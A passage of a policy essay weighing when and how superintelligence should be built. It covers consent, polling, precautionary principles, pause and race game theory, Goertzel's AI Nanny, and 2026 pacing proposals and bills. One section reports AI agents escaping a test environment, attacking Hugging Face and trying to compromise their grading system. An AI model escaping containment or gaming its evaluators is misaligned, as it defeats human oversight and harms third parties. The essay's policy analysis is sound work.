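Häggström asks for a solid majority, because nothing would ever happen if everyone had to agree. But majority support is a different kind of justification from consent. A majority of the patients in a ward can't vote to operate on one who refuses. Majority support gives a decision legitimacy, meaning that the people who made it had the authority to make it, which is why citizens accept many laws they voted against.

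If a company secretly launched a superintelligence that ended disease and poverty within a decade without killing anyone, the launch would be a triumph judged by its outcomes. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* argues that companies already act tyrannically by deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Good outcomes would not answer that charge, because the company would still have made a decision that belonged to everyone. A consequentialist can count self-government as one of the good things in a future and rate a future without it lower, but most people who object to a benevolent dictator don't object only because the outcome is worse.

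The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that even a safe, well-aligned superintelligence could take control of collective life away from the public, and that people who relied on it to solve their problems might lose the ability to solve them themselves. He concludes that a company trying to build superintelligence puts democracy at risk unless it has worked out how the public could keep meaningful control.

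Lazar's conclusion comes from a method he calls anticipatory ethics. While there is still time to change a technology's design, he looks for particular features that would make harm or benefit more likely if companies released it into a world with today's institutions. He does this instead of trying to predict whether the technology will be good overall. For example, AI agents that act for their users may strengthen the large platforms that supply them. He limits the method to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from present systems and societies.

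This avoids much of the difficulty of predicting whether a transition will be good or bad, because a developer can fix a hazard without knowing how the whole future will turn out. It helps less with choosing a date, since a list of hazards and opportunities doesn't show when the opportunities outweigh the hazards. Lazar suspects that transformative AI falls inside the horizon, because it will probably resemble existing systems and arrive in a fairly familiar world. That is plausible for AI that automates most jobs, but less plausible for the machines at the end of an intelligence explosion.

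The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, combines tests of safety and legitimacy. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A reader of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted polling in which 64% of people wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe and 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

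Both conditions have to hold, so a public eager for cures could not overrule worried scientists, and confident scientists could not overrule a worried public. Neither condition depends on how much harm waiting would cause, so someone who followed the statement would keep the ban even if a launch would save more lives than it risked, as long as many scientists still disagreed. Keeping it makes sense if the ban protects rights, but looks like a mistake if only expected valence matters. The statement also doesn't specify how broad a consensus must be or which countries' publics count. With experts as divided as the surveys suggest, a strict reading would postpone superintelligence for a long time.

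Americans have not given their support so far. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly.

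Bostrom's models imply that old people should most favor speed, because they have the least time to wait. The AP-NORC poll fits this, as adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. But YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found the opposite, with 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of older adults content with the present pace. If age affects people's views, the effect is small enough that a change of wording or sample can hide it.

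These polls are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Someone who fears for their job may say AI is moving too fast without having thought about extinction, and we can't tell from their answer how long they would wait for a cure for cancer. Americans are also only about 4% of the people a launch would affect. Still, it would be hard to claim public consent for going faster when fewer than one person in ten wants that.

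Majority support for slowing AI development does not give any particular body a mandate to do it, because people agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI.

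### Two rules for dangerous technology

Many treaties contain a precautionary principle for dealing with uncertain dangers. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, reprinted in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, forbids states to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Wingspread Declaration is stricter. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

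Max More of the Extropy Institute wrote a rival to the precautionary principle in 2004. *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under the principle, decision-makers should judge risks and opportunities by the available science rather than popular perception, account for the losses from restrictions and missed opportunities, prefer measures proportionate to the probability and size of the effects, and protect the freedom to experiment. Those who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof. The 2005 version adds that the process should stay open to everyone affected and that decision-makers should set a time to revisit their decision.

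More's main complaint is that precaution ignores the dangers of doing nothing. Kevin Kelly makes the same point on his website, The Technium, warning that the status quo has hidden harms in a fast-changing world. They are right about the Wingspread version, which calls for measures against threats to human health. A launch threatens human health, but so does a ban, because people will die of diseases that AI could have cured. Applied evenly, the rule seems to require measures against both, and it gives a clear answer only if people decide in advance to look at just one of them.

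Rio's version does better because it requires measures to be cost-effective. Under it, a government can't justify inaction by saying it is waiting for scientists to be certain that AI is dangerous, but the principle doesn't specify how much delay to AI is cost-effective. The 1985 ozone convention used similar reasoning to justify early action against a possibly irreversible danger. That action meant finding substitutes for some chemicals, a far smaller sacrifice than postponing cures for most diseases.

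Max More's proactionary principle compares the effects of allowing a technology with those of restricting it, as any decision about a Singularity must. Some of its rules strongly favour haste. It puts known threats, such as disease, ahead of hypothetical ones, such as a hostile superintelligence. It also prefers learning by acting, and prefers compensation to prohibition. This works for a faulty drug but fails for a mistake that kills everyone. Other rules favour delay, since he allows restrictions when a harm is both severe and fairly probable, and gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 20% could therefore support a long delay under More's principle.

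The two principles differ most when the risk is disputed. Nobody can prove whether a superintelligence would be safe, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will lose. Assigning that burden therefore largely settles the question before anyone looks at the evidence. In a 2010 report on synthetic biology, a US presidential commission on bioethics rejected both extremes and recommended flexible oversight. That avoids an arbitrary burden of proof, though overseers would still need some way to decide when a risk was acceptable.

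### Using more than one standard

One way to combine these standards is to treat rights as limits on maximising. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* describes Nozick's idea of "side-constraints", which forbid certain harms even when they would lead to the best outcome. A decision-maker would rule out every date that violates someone's rights and choose the best of the rest. This can sacrifice only a modest amount of value. Suppose we return to the earlier example, in which a launch risk of 20% falls at a continuous rate of 10% per year, and add a rule that nobody may impose more than a given risk of death without consent.

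| Rule | Wait | Chance that humanity gets through | Chance that a person with 40 years left gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise that person's chance | None | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Maximise humanity's chance | 23 years | 93.6% | 55.1% |
| Impose a risk of 1% at most | 30 years | 93.2% | 46.8% |
| Impose a risk of 0.1% at most | 53 years | 89.9% | 26.6% |

A limit of 1% leaves humanity less than half a percentage point worse off than its best possible date would, but it leaves people already alive much worse off. People who defend the limit as a protection for individuals therefore have to explain why so many individuals would do better without it. They can say that a right protects a person's authority over their own life as well as their life expectancy, which is also why a surgeon must respect a patient's refusal.

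Many philosophers think that even serious rights give way if enough is at stake. It may be permissible, for example, to break one person's arm to save a million people. This moderate position becomes unstable when the stakes are astronomical. If 10³⁸ future lives count, almost any action that slightly improved their chances would be permissible whatever rights it violated, and rights would never constrain the decisions where they matter most. A moderate who wants rights to affect the timing of a Singularity must limit how far such numbers can add up.

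People who are unsure which moral theory is true could average the theories' verdicts, weighted by how likely each theory is to be correct. But a theory that assigns 10³⁸ units to a choice will dominate the average even if it has only a 1% chance of being true, and it isn't obvious how to put a right and a quantity of happiness on one scale. Barnett, more informally, gives substantial weight both to people now alive and to the long-term good of all beings, and favors acceleration because he finds the case for it clearer. His result depends partly on which theories he includes, because he gives no weight to rights of the kind his critic had in mind.

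Bostrom and Ord have proposed a "moral parliament" to deal with the problem of large numbers. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose someone gives 40% of the seats to a person-affecting view, 35% to an impersonal view and 25% to a theory of rights with a 1% limit. In the example above, the delegates for these views prefer waits of zero, 23 and 30 years respectively. The 23-year wait beats an immediate launch by 60 votes to 40 and beats the 30-year wait by 75 to 25. A theory doesn't get more votes because it puts more at stake. In bargaining, the rights delegates might accept the 23-year wait more readily if the others agreed to a worldwide vote before the launch.

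The outcome depends on how the seats are divided among moral views, and two reasonable people could divide them very differently. If delegates for the person-affecting view held 55% of the seats, they could insist on launching at once. The delegates are also imagined by whoever is deciding. A developer who consulted such a parliament might decide more wisely than one who maximised expected valence, but the people exposed to the risk would still not have had a vote.

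## From a preferred date to a workable policy

The imaginary delegates can get a 23-year wait by voting for it, but Bostrom acknowledges that nobody actually controls the date of a Singularity. Rival companies in several countries are building more capable AI, governments can help or hinder them, and each has its own reasons to hurry. Someone who knew the best date would still have to consider the effects of trying to bring it about.

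### When half a pause is worse than none

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them is impossible, meeting the others isn't always the best course and can even do harm. The usual example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river. An ideal economy would have neither monopoly nor pollution. But monopolists keep prices high by producing less than competing firms would, so if nobody can stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may make the river dirtier.

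An ideal pause in AI development would bind every developer. Suppose a careful developer who builds superintelligence first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 50% chance. Suppose also that a pause halves the risk for any developer who complies with it.

| Policy | Chance that a careless developer is first | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 20% | 26% |
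| Everyone pauses | 20% | 13% |
| Only careful developers pause, with a long lead | 30% | 22% |
| Only careful developers pause, with a short lead | 60% | 34% |

A pause by careful developers alone helps only if a careless developer has less than a 40% chance of finishing first. If the careful developers have a short lead, pausing is worse than not pausing, even though it makes each of them safer.

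Campaigners can try for a universal pause, but they can't choose which row of this table they get. They need at least a 38% chance of success to justify trying if failure would lead to the last row, but any chance is enough if failure would leave things as they were. Two people who agree that a universal pause would be best can therefore disagree about campaigning for one because they expect different outcomes if the campaign fails.

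### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the push for one, could do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares have answers to several of them, as does Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, who argued for restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022).

A pause in AI development might move the work to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. A pause that exempted national security would push it into the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a pause in one country is not enough, and want a worldwide treaty. They also think a careful developer would kill everyone almost as surely as a careless one. If they are right, it hardly matters who finishes first, and even a pause that some developers evade is worth having as long as it delays whoever does. If care does make a difference,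 moving the work to less careful developers could increase the danger. But Grace argues that convincing people of the danger may not be very hard, and a rival who believes in it has their own reason to stop.

An agreement would also tempt its parties to cheat, because a secret programme could get ahead while the others held back. Yudkowsky and Soares propose international monitoring of powerful chips, and suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without it. Large data centres are hard to hide and few companies can make the most advanced chips, so compliance would be easier to check than it is for biological weapons. As a last resort, countries would destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even if it belonged to a nuclear power. That could start a war, a risk few governments would accept unless they shared Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the danger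 from AI.

Monitoring also gets harder with time. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train, and better algorithms cut that number to a third every year. After ten years, two chips would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, which means policing what researchers study and publish as well as the chips companies own.

If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, a five-year pause would let them resume with 32 times as much computing power. Bostrom fears that this would be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have no experience of living with systems of intermediate strength. Supporters of a pause can reply that the leap is a reason to restrict chips as well as training, or to lift the limits in steps.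 Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, though they would still want many to run existing models.

The institutions that enforce a ban might outlast the need for it. Bostrom thinks a strictly enforced worldwide ban could lead towards some sort of global totalitarianism. Supporters of a ban can point out that inspectors have monitored nuclear material for decades without governing anyone, and that very few people own thousands of AI chips. Grace adds that coordination seldom requires a world government, since norms, caution or ordinary regulation often hold people back. These are good replies for a pause of a few years. But if two chips ever became enough to build something dangerous, inspectors would have to watch almost everyone.

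A pause might never end. Bostrom compares the people who would have to end it to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but always prefers to go in later. The people in charge might also always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Their best reply is that a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible.

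How much this matters depends on how bad it would be to give up superintelligence permanently. In the example above, a universal pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 26% to 13%. If giving up superintelligence permanently is as bad as a catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if it has less than a 15% chance of becoming permanent. If a world without superintelligence is half as good as one where superintelligence succeeds, the limit rises to 35%.

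Bostrom also worries about false alarms. If people ignore a call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they may not listen the next time. One test came in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The companies carried on without disaster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the request made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the same essay calls for slower progress now, and the heads of two rival companies endorsed it within a day, so the failure of the first call does not seem to have kept people from listening to the second.

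Some kinds of pause avoid more of these dangers than others. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would also be more likely to last too long, especially if it came from a popular movement that had stigmatised superintelligence. A worldwide prohibition could close the military loophole but would be the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom sees some promise in a smaller agreement in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

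### How a race could go wrong

People who want to go faster often say that if they don't build superintelligence, a rival will. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, predicted that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to imitate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first.

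Even if the prediction is right, whether it justifies racing depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose two sides are competing, and each scores its own safe success at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. A side that races alone finishes first 90% of the time. If both race or both hold back, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows one side's expected score.

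| Value of a rival's safe success | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45 | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| 60 | 72 | 67 | 45 | 48 |
| 90 | 86 | 69 | 64 | 57 |

If a rival's success is worth nothing, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 30 when they could have had 45. If it is worth 60, each side should hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and race if it doesn't. If it is worth 90, each side should hold back even if the other races. Grace similarly objects to calling AI an arms race without checking the payoffs, since there is little reason to want to win if the winner would probably die too.

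Inspections and treaties can therefore help a lot in the middle case, where each side races only because it mistrusts the other. They are much harder to make work when each side thinks the other's victory would be as bad as extinction, because both then gain from cheating. Politicians who describe a rival's victory that way make this situation more likely.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) explain in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that racing raises the risk because developers spend less on safety research, are less willing to wait while someone tests a system, and avoid methods of control that use a lot of computing power or make the AI less capable. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race and found that the danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about one another's progress.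 This last finding complicates the case for openness, since the inspections that make a pause possible could make a race more dangerous if the pause broke down.

A careful company might join the race to reduce the total risk. In the first example, suppose that without this company a careless developer has a 30% chance of finishing first, which makes the total risk 29%. By joining, the company cuts that chance to 20% and the total risk to 26%. But if the extra competition hurries everyone enough to raise each developer's risk by an eighth, the total rises back to slightly above 29%, which cancels the benefit of joining.

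Amodei acknowledges this tension. He says being ahead accelerates the whole field but also helps Anthropic start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Something like this happened in September 2026, when he promised to give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to do the same. This is encouraging, but letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its competitive position.

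### Is it coming anyway?

If the transition is inevitable, both pausing and racing may look pointless. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), Barnett's company Mechanize argues that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Inventors often reach the same idea separately, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Isolated civilisations also developed many of the same things. Mechanize concludes that AI will eventually take over all human work, and that people can only choose whether to hasten this or leave it to others.

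Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would have carried on. But both men were trying to build it, so their case doesn't show what happens when everyone who could build a technology agrees not to.

There are several such cases. Molecular biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, the following year to agree on safety rules. Nobody is known to have cloned a human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Grace's examples also include geoengineering, nuclear power and a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of such vaccines for decades. The vaccine case should trouble both sides, because it shows that people can hold back a technology with large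 benefits and that doing so can be a terrible mistake.

Mechanize argues, convincingly for most of these examples, that the technologies offered fairly small advantages or had substitutes. A country doesn't fall behind by not cloning babies, but AI could make it both richer and militarily stronger. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* adds that the scientists at Asilomar were not in the middle of a gold rush. Weapons are a closer comparison, and attempts to restrict them have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built an enormous programme to make them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today.

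These cases suggest that a permanent worldwide ban is unlikely to hold, but people may still be able to delay a technology by ten or twenty years. Restrictions on cloning and vaccines lasted at least that long. A transition could be inevitable in the long run and still come at a time that people can influence. Trying to hasten it also makes sense only if people can change its timing.

In a long essay published in January 2026, Amodei also described humanity's rite of passage as "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He meant that powerful AI was inevitable but that disaster could still be avoided. Semafor reports that the essay urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complained that Amodei was committing himself to the race and ruling out most ways of stopping it, arguing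 that others would go ahead regardless. The complaint has some force because Anthropic is one of the companies the others cite as a reason to hurry.

### A machine to hold back the others

Goertzel also thought that nobody could halt technology, but drew a different conclusion. He proposed an "AI Nanny" in 2011 and developed the idea in a 2012 journal article. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and have worldwide surveillance and an army of robots. It would prevent people from creating dangerous technologies, then hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, people would work out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

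The plan addresses two of the main problems with a pause. It doesn't need rival governments to keep trusting one another, because the machine would enforce the pause. It would also reduce the harm done by waiting, because the machine would help to abolish disease and involuntary death. When someone objected that people might solve the remaining problems after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, Goertzel replied that everyone would be alive and enjoying themselves.

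The usual objection is that building a safe AI nanny requires most of the same solutions as building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel disagreed because he thought the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigned itself, which the nanny would have strong inhibitions against doing. He has a point, but most of the difficulty remains. The nanny should not do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, so it would have to predict the informed judgement of billions of people and be motivated to respect it. Its builders would also have to give it these goals. Goertzel expected this to be manageable for an AI designed around explicit goals, and harder for one whose inner workings its designers barely understood. Today's leading AI systems are much closer to the second kind.

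A guardian also doesn't delay the most dangerous step, because its builders would have to create a machine more intelligent than themselves. They would have a reason to do it quickly, before someone else built an unrestrained one, and a mistake could then last for two centuries. When asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the guardian took over, Goertzel answered, "Oops." He claimed only that he knew of no better realistic plan, not that this one was safe. He found the idea odious and called his article a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms.

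### Agreeing on a direction

Each of these plans aims at a particular outcome, and people with different values want different outcomes. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn try to avoid this problem with what they call a "vector field" approach. In physics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in space, like the wind arrows on a weather map. Their version assigns an arrow to every political or moral position, showing which way someone who holds it should move if superintelligence is coming.

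Let *X* be how much emphasis a person now thinks governments should give to some aim, such as economic equality, and let *Y* be the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence. The task is to find a function

*f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*)

that gives the emphasis the same person should favour in those circumstances. If *f* simply adds something to *X*, an egalitarian and a libertarian should both give equality more weight than they do now, even though they will still disagree about how much it deserves. The method is useful only if *f* follows some pattern. If it gave an unrelated answer for every ideology, it would be no more than a list.

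Several of the resulting policy directions concern timing. The risk of extinction is unusually high, so nearly everyone should want more work on safety than they would for an ordinary technology. Failures of cooperation could be catastrophic, so they should also put more effort into helping rivals coordinate. But superintelligence could greatly extend the lives of people who live to see it, so anyone who wants to survive has a reason to care about speed. Bostrom and colleagues leave each person to balance speed against eventual success according to their own values.

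The approach is good at finding steps that opponents can take together, but it can't determine how far to go when the preferred directions conflict. The theory of the second best also implies that a short step in the right direction can make things worse. Even if all developers should slow down, it doesn't follow that one should do so alone. The safest steps are those that leave people better off even if nobody takes the next one. Creating the means to slow down comes closer to this than one developer slowing down alone, though it still carries some risk.

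In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to use the tools yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned response is better than a panicked one.

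### Bills and promises in late 2026

An accident that month made the subject more urgent. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model. This temporary pause, by one company for its own reasons, was of the sort Bostrom prefers.

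In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He doesn't want to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

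Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted the idea. China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering. Beijing had an obvious reason to be unimpressed, since Amodei paired the proposal with tighter controls on chip exports, meant to preserve the democracies' lead. President Trump has also rejected a slowdown, for fear of losing ground to China. This looks like the middle row of the racing table at best, with each side citing the other as its reason not to stop.

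American companies also face a legal obstacle. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output or innovation. Without government help, companies therefore cannot coordinate safely, and each can offer only what it is prepared to do alone.

Anthropic made such an offer on November 30. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its own next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was appalled. He had compared the September plan to a driver slowing from 90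 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and he now thinks 85 km/h is a more accurate figure than 50.

His frustration is partly justified. If superintelligence is six generations of models away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the range that Amodei says could make a large difference. These totals overstate the delay, because developers could continue their research with older models while they waited. The voluntary promise therefore has little value as a delay, and is best understood as a trial of the legal rule. According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Amodei promised at the United Nations in September to slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but companies have to decide how much is necessary while their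 rivals continue to develop new models.

The most drastic American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

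The bill shows how much a policy's effect can depend on its definitions. A summary by its sponsors, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), says the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which could arguably include some models already in use. The press release printed in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* says it covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. A company might have to destroy a product that millions of people use under the first wording, but might not have to stop until the next model or the one after under the second.

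On its own, the bill would bind developers in only one country, which is how Bostrom's first problem begins. Its sponsors try to address this by making it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Whether the bill made people safer would depend largely on whether that policy succeeded before foreign developers caught up. The bill also aims for a permanent ban, and Bostrom considers permanence a danger. A permanent ban makes sense to someone who thinks nobody will ever build superintelligence safely, but someone who only wants more time for safety work should prefer the temporary pause alone.

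In November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered an alternative to both in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*. They think AI will transform society and its capabilities will keep improving fast, but its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations can change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

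People can build resilience without agreeing on a date, and a single hospital or power company can improve its own defences without waiting for anyone else. The AI attack on Hugging Face illustrates the case for resilience. The company's co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council that it had used AI to defend itself, and had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Restrictions meant to make AI safer had hindered the company's defence, a small example of the second-best problem.

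The proposal depends heavily on its forecast of how quickly AI will change society. If the changes come only as fast as institutions can adapt, people will have time to notice failures and strengthen their defences. If automated research leads to a superintelligence within a few years, those defences may be no more ready than Buterin's, and hospitals cannot prepare for a machine able to kill everyone. People who expect that will still want a way to slow development, but they have no reason to oppose better defences while they look for one.
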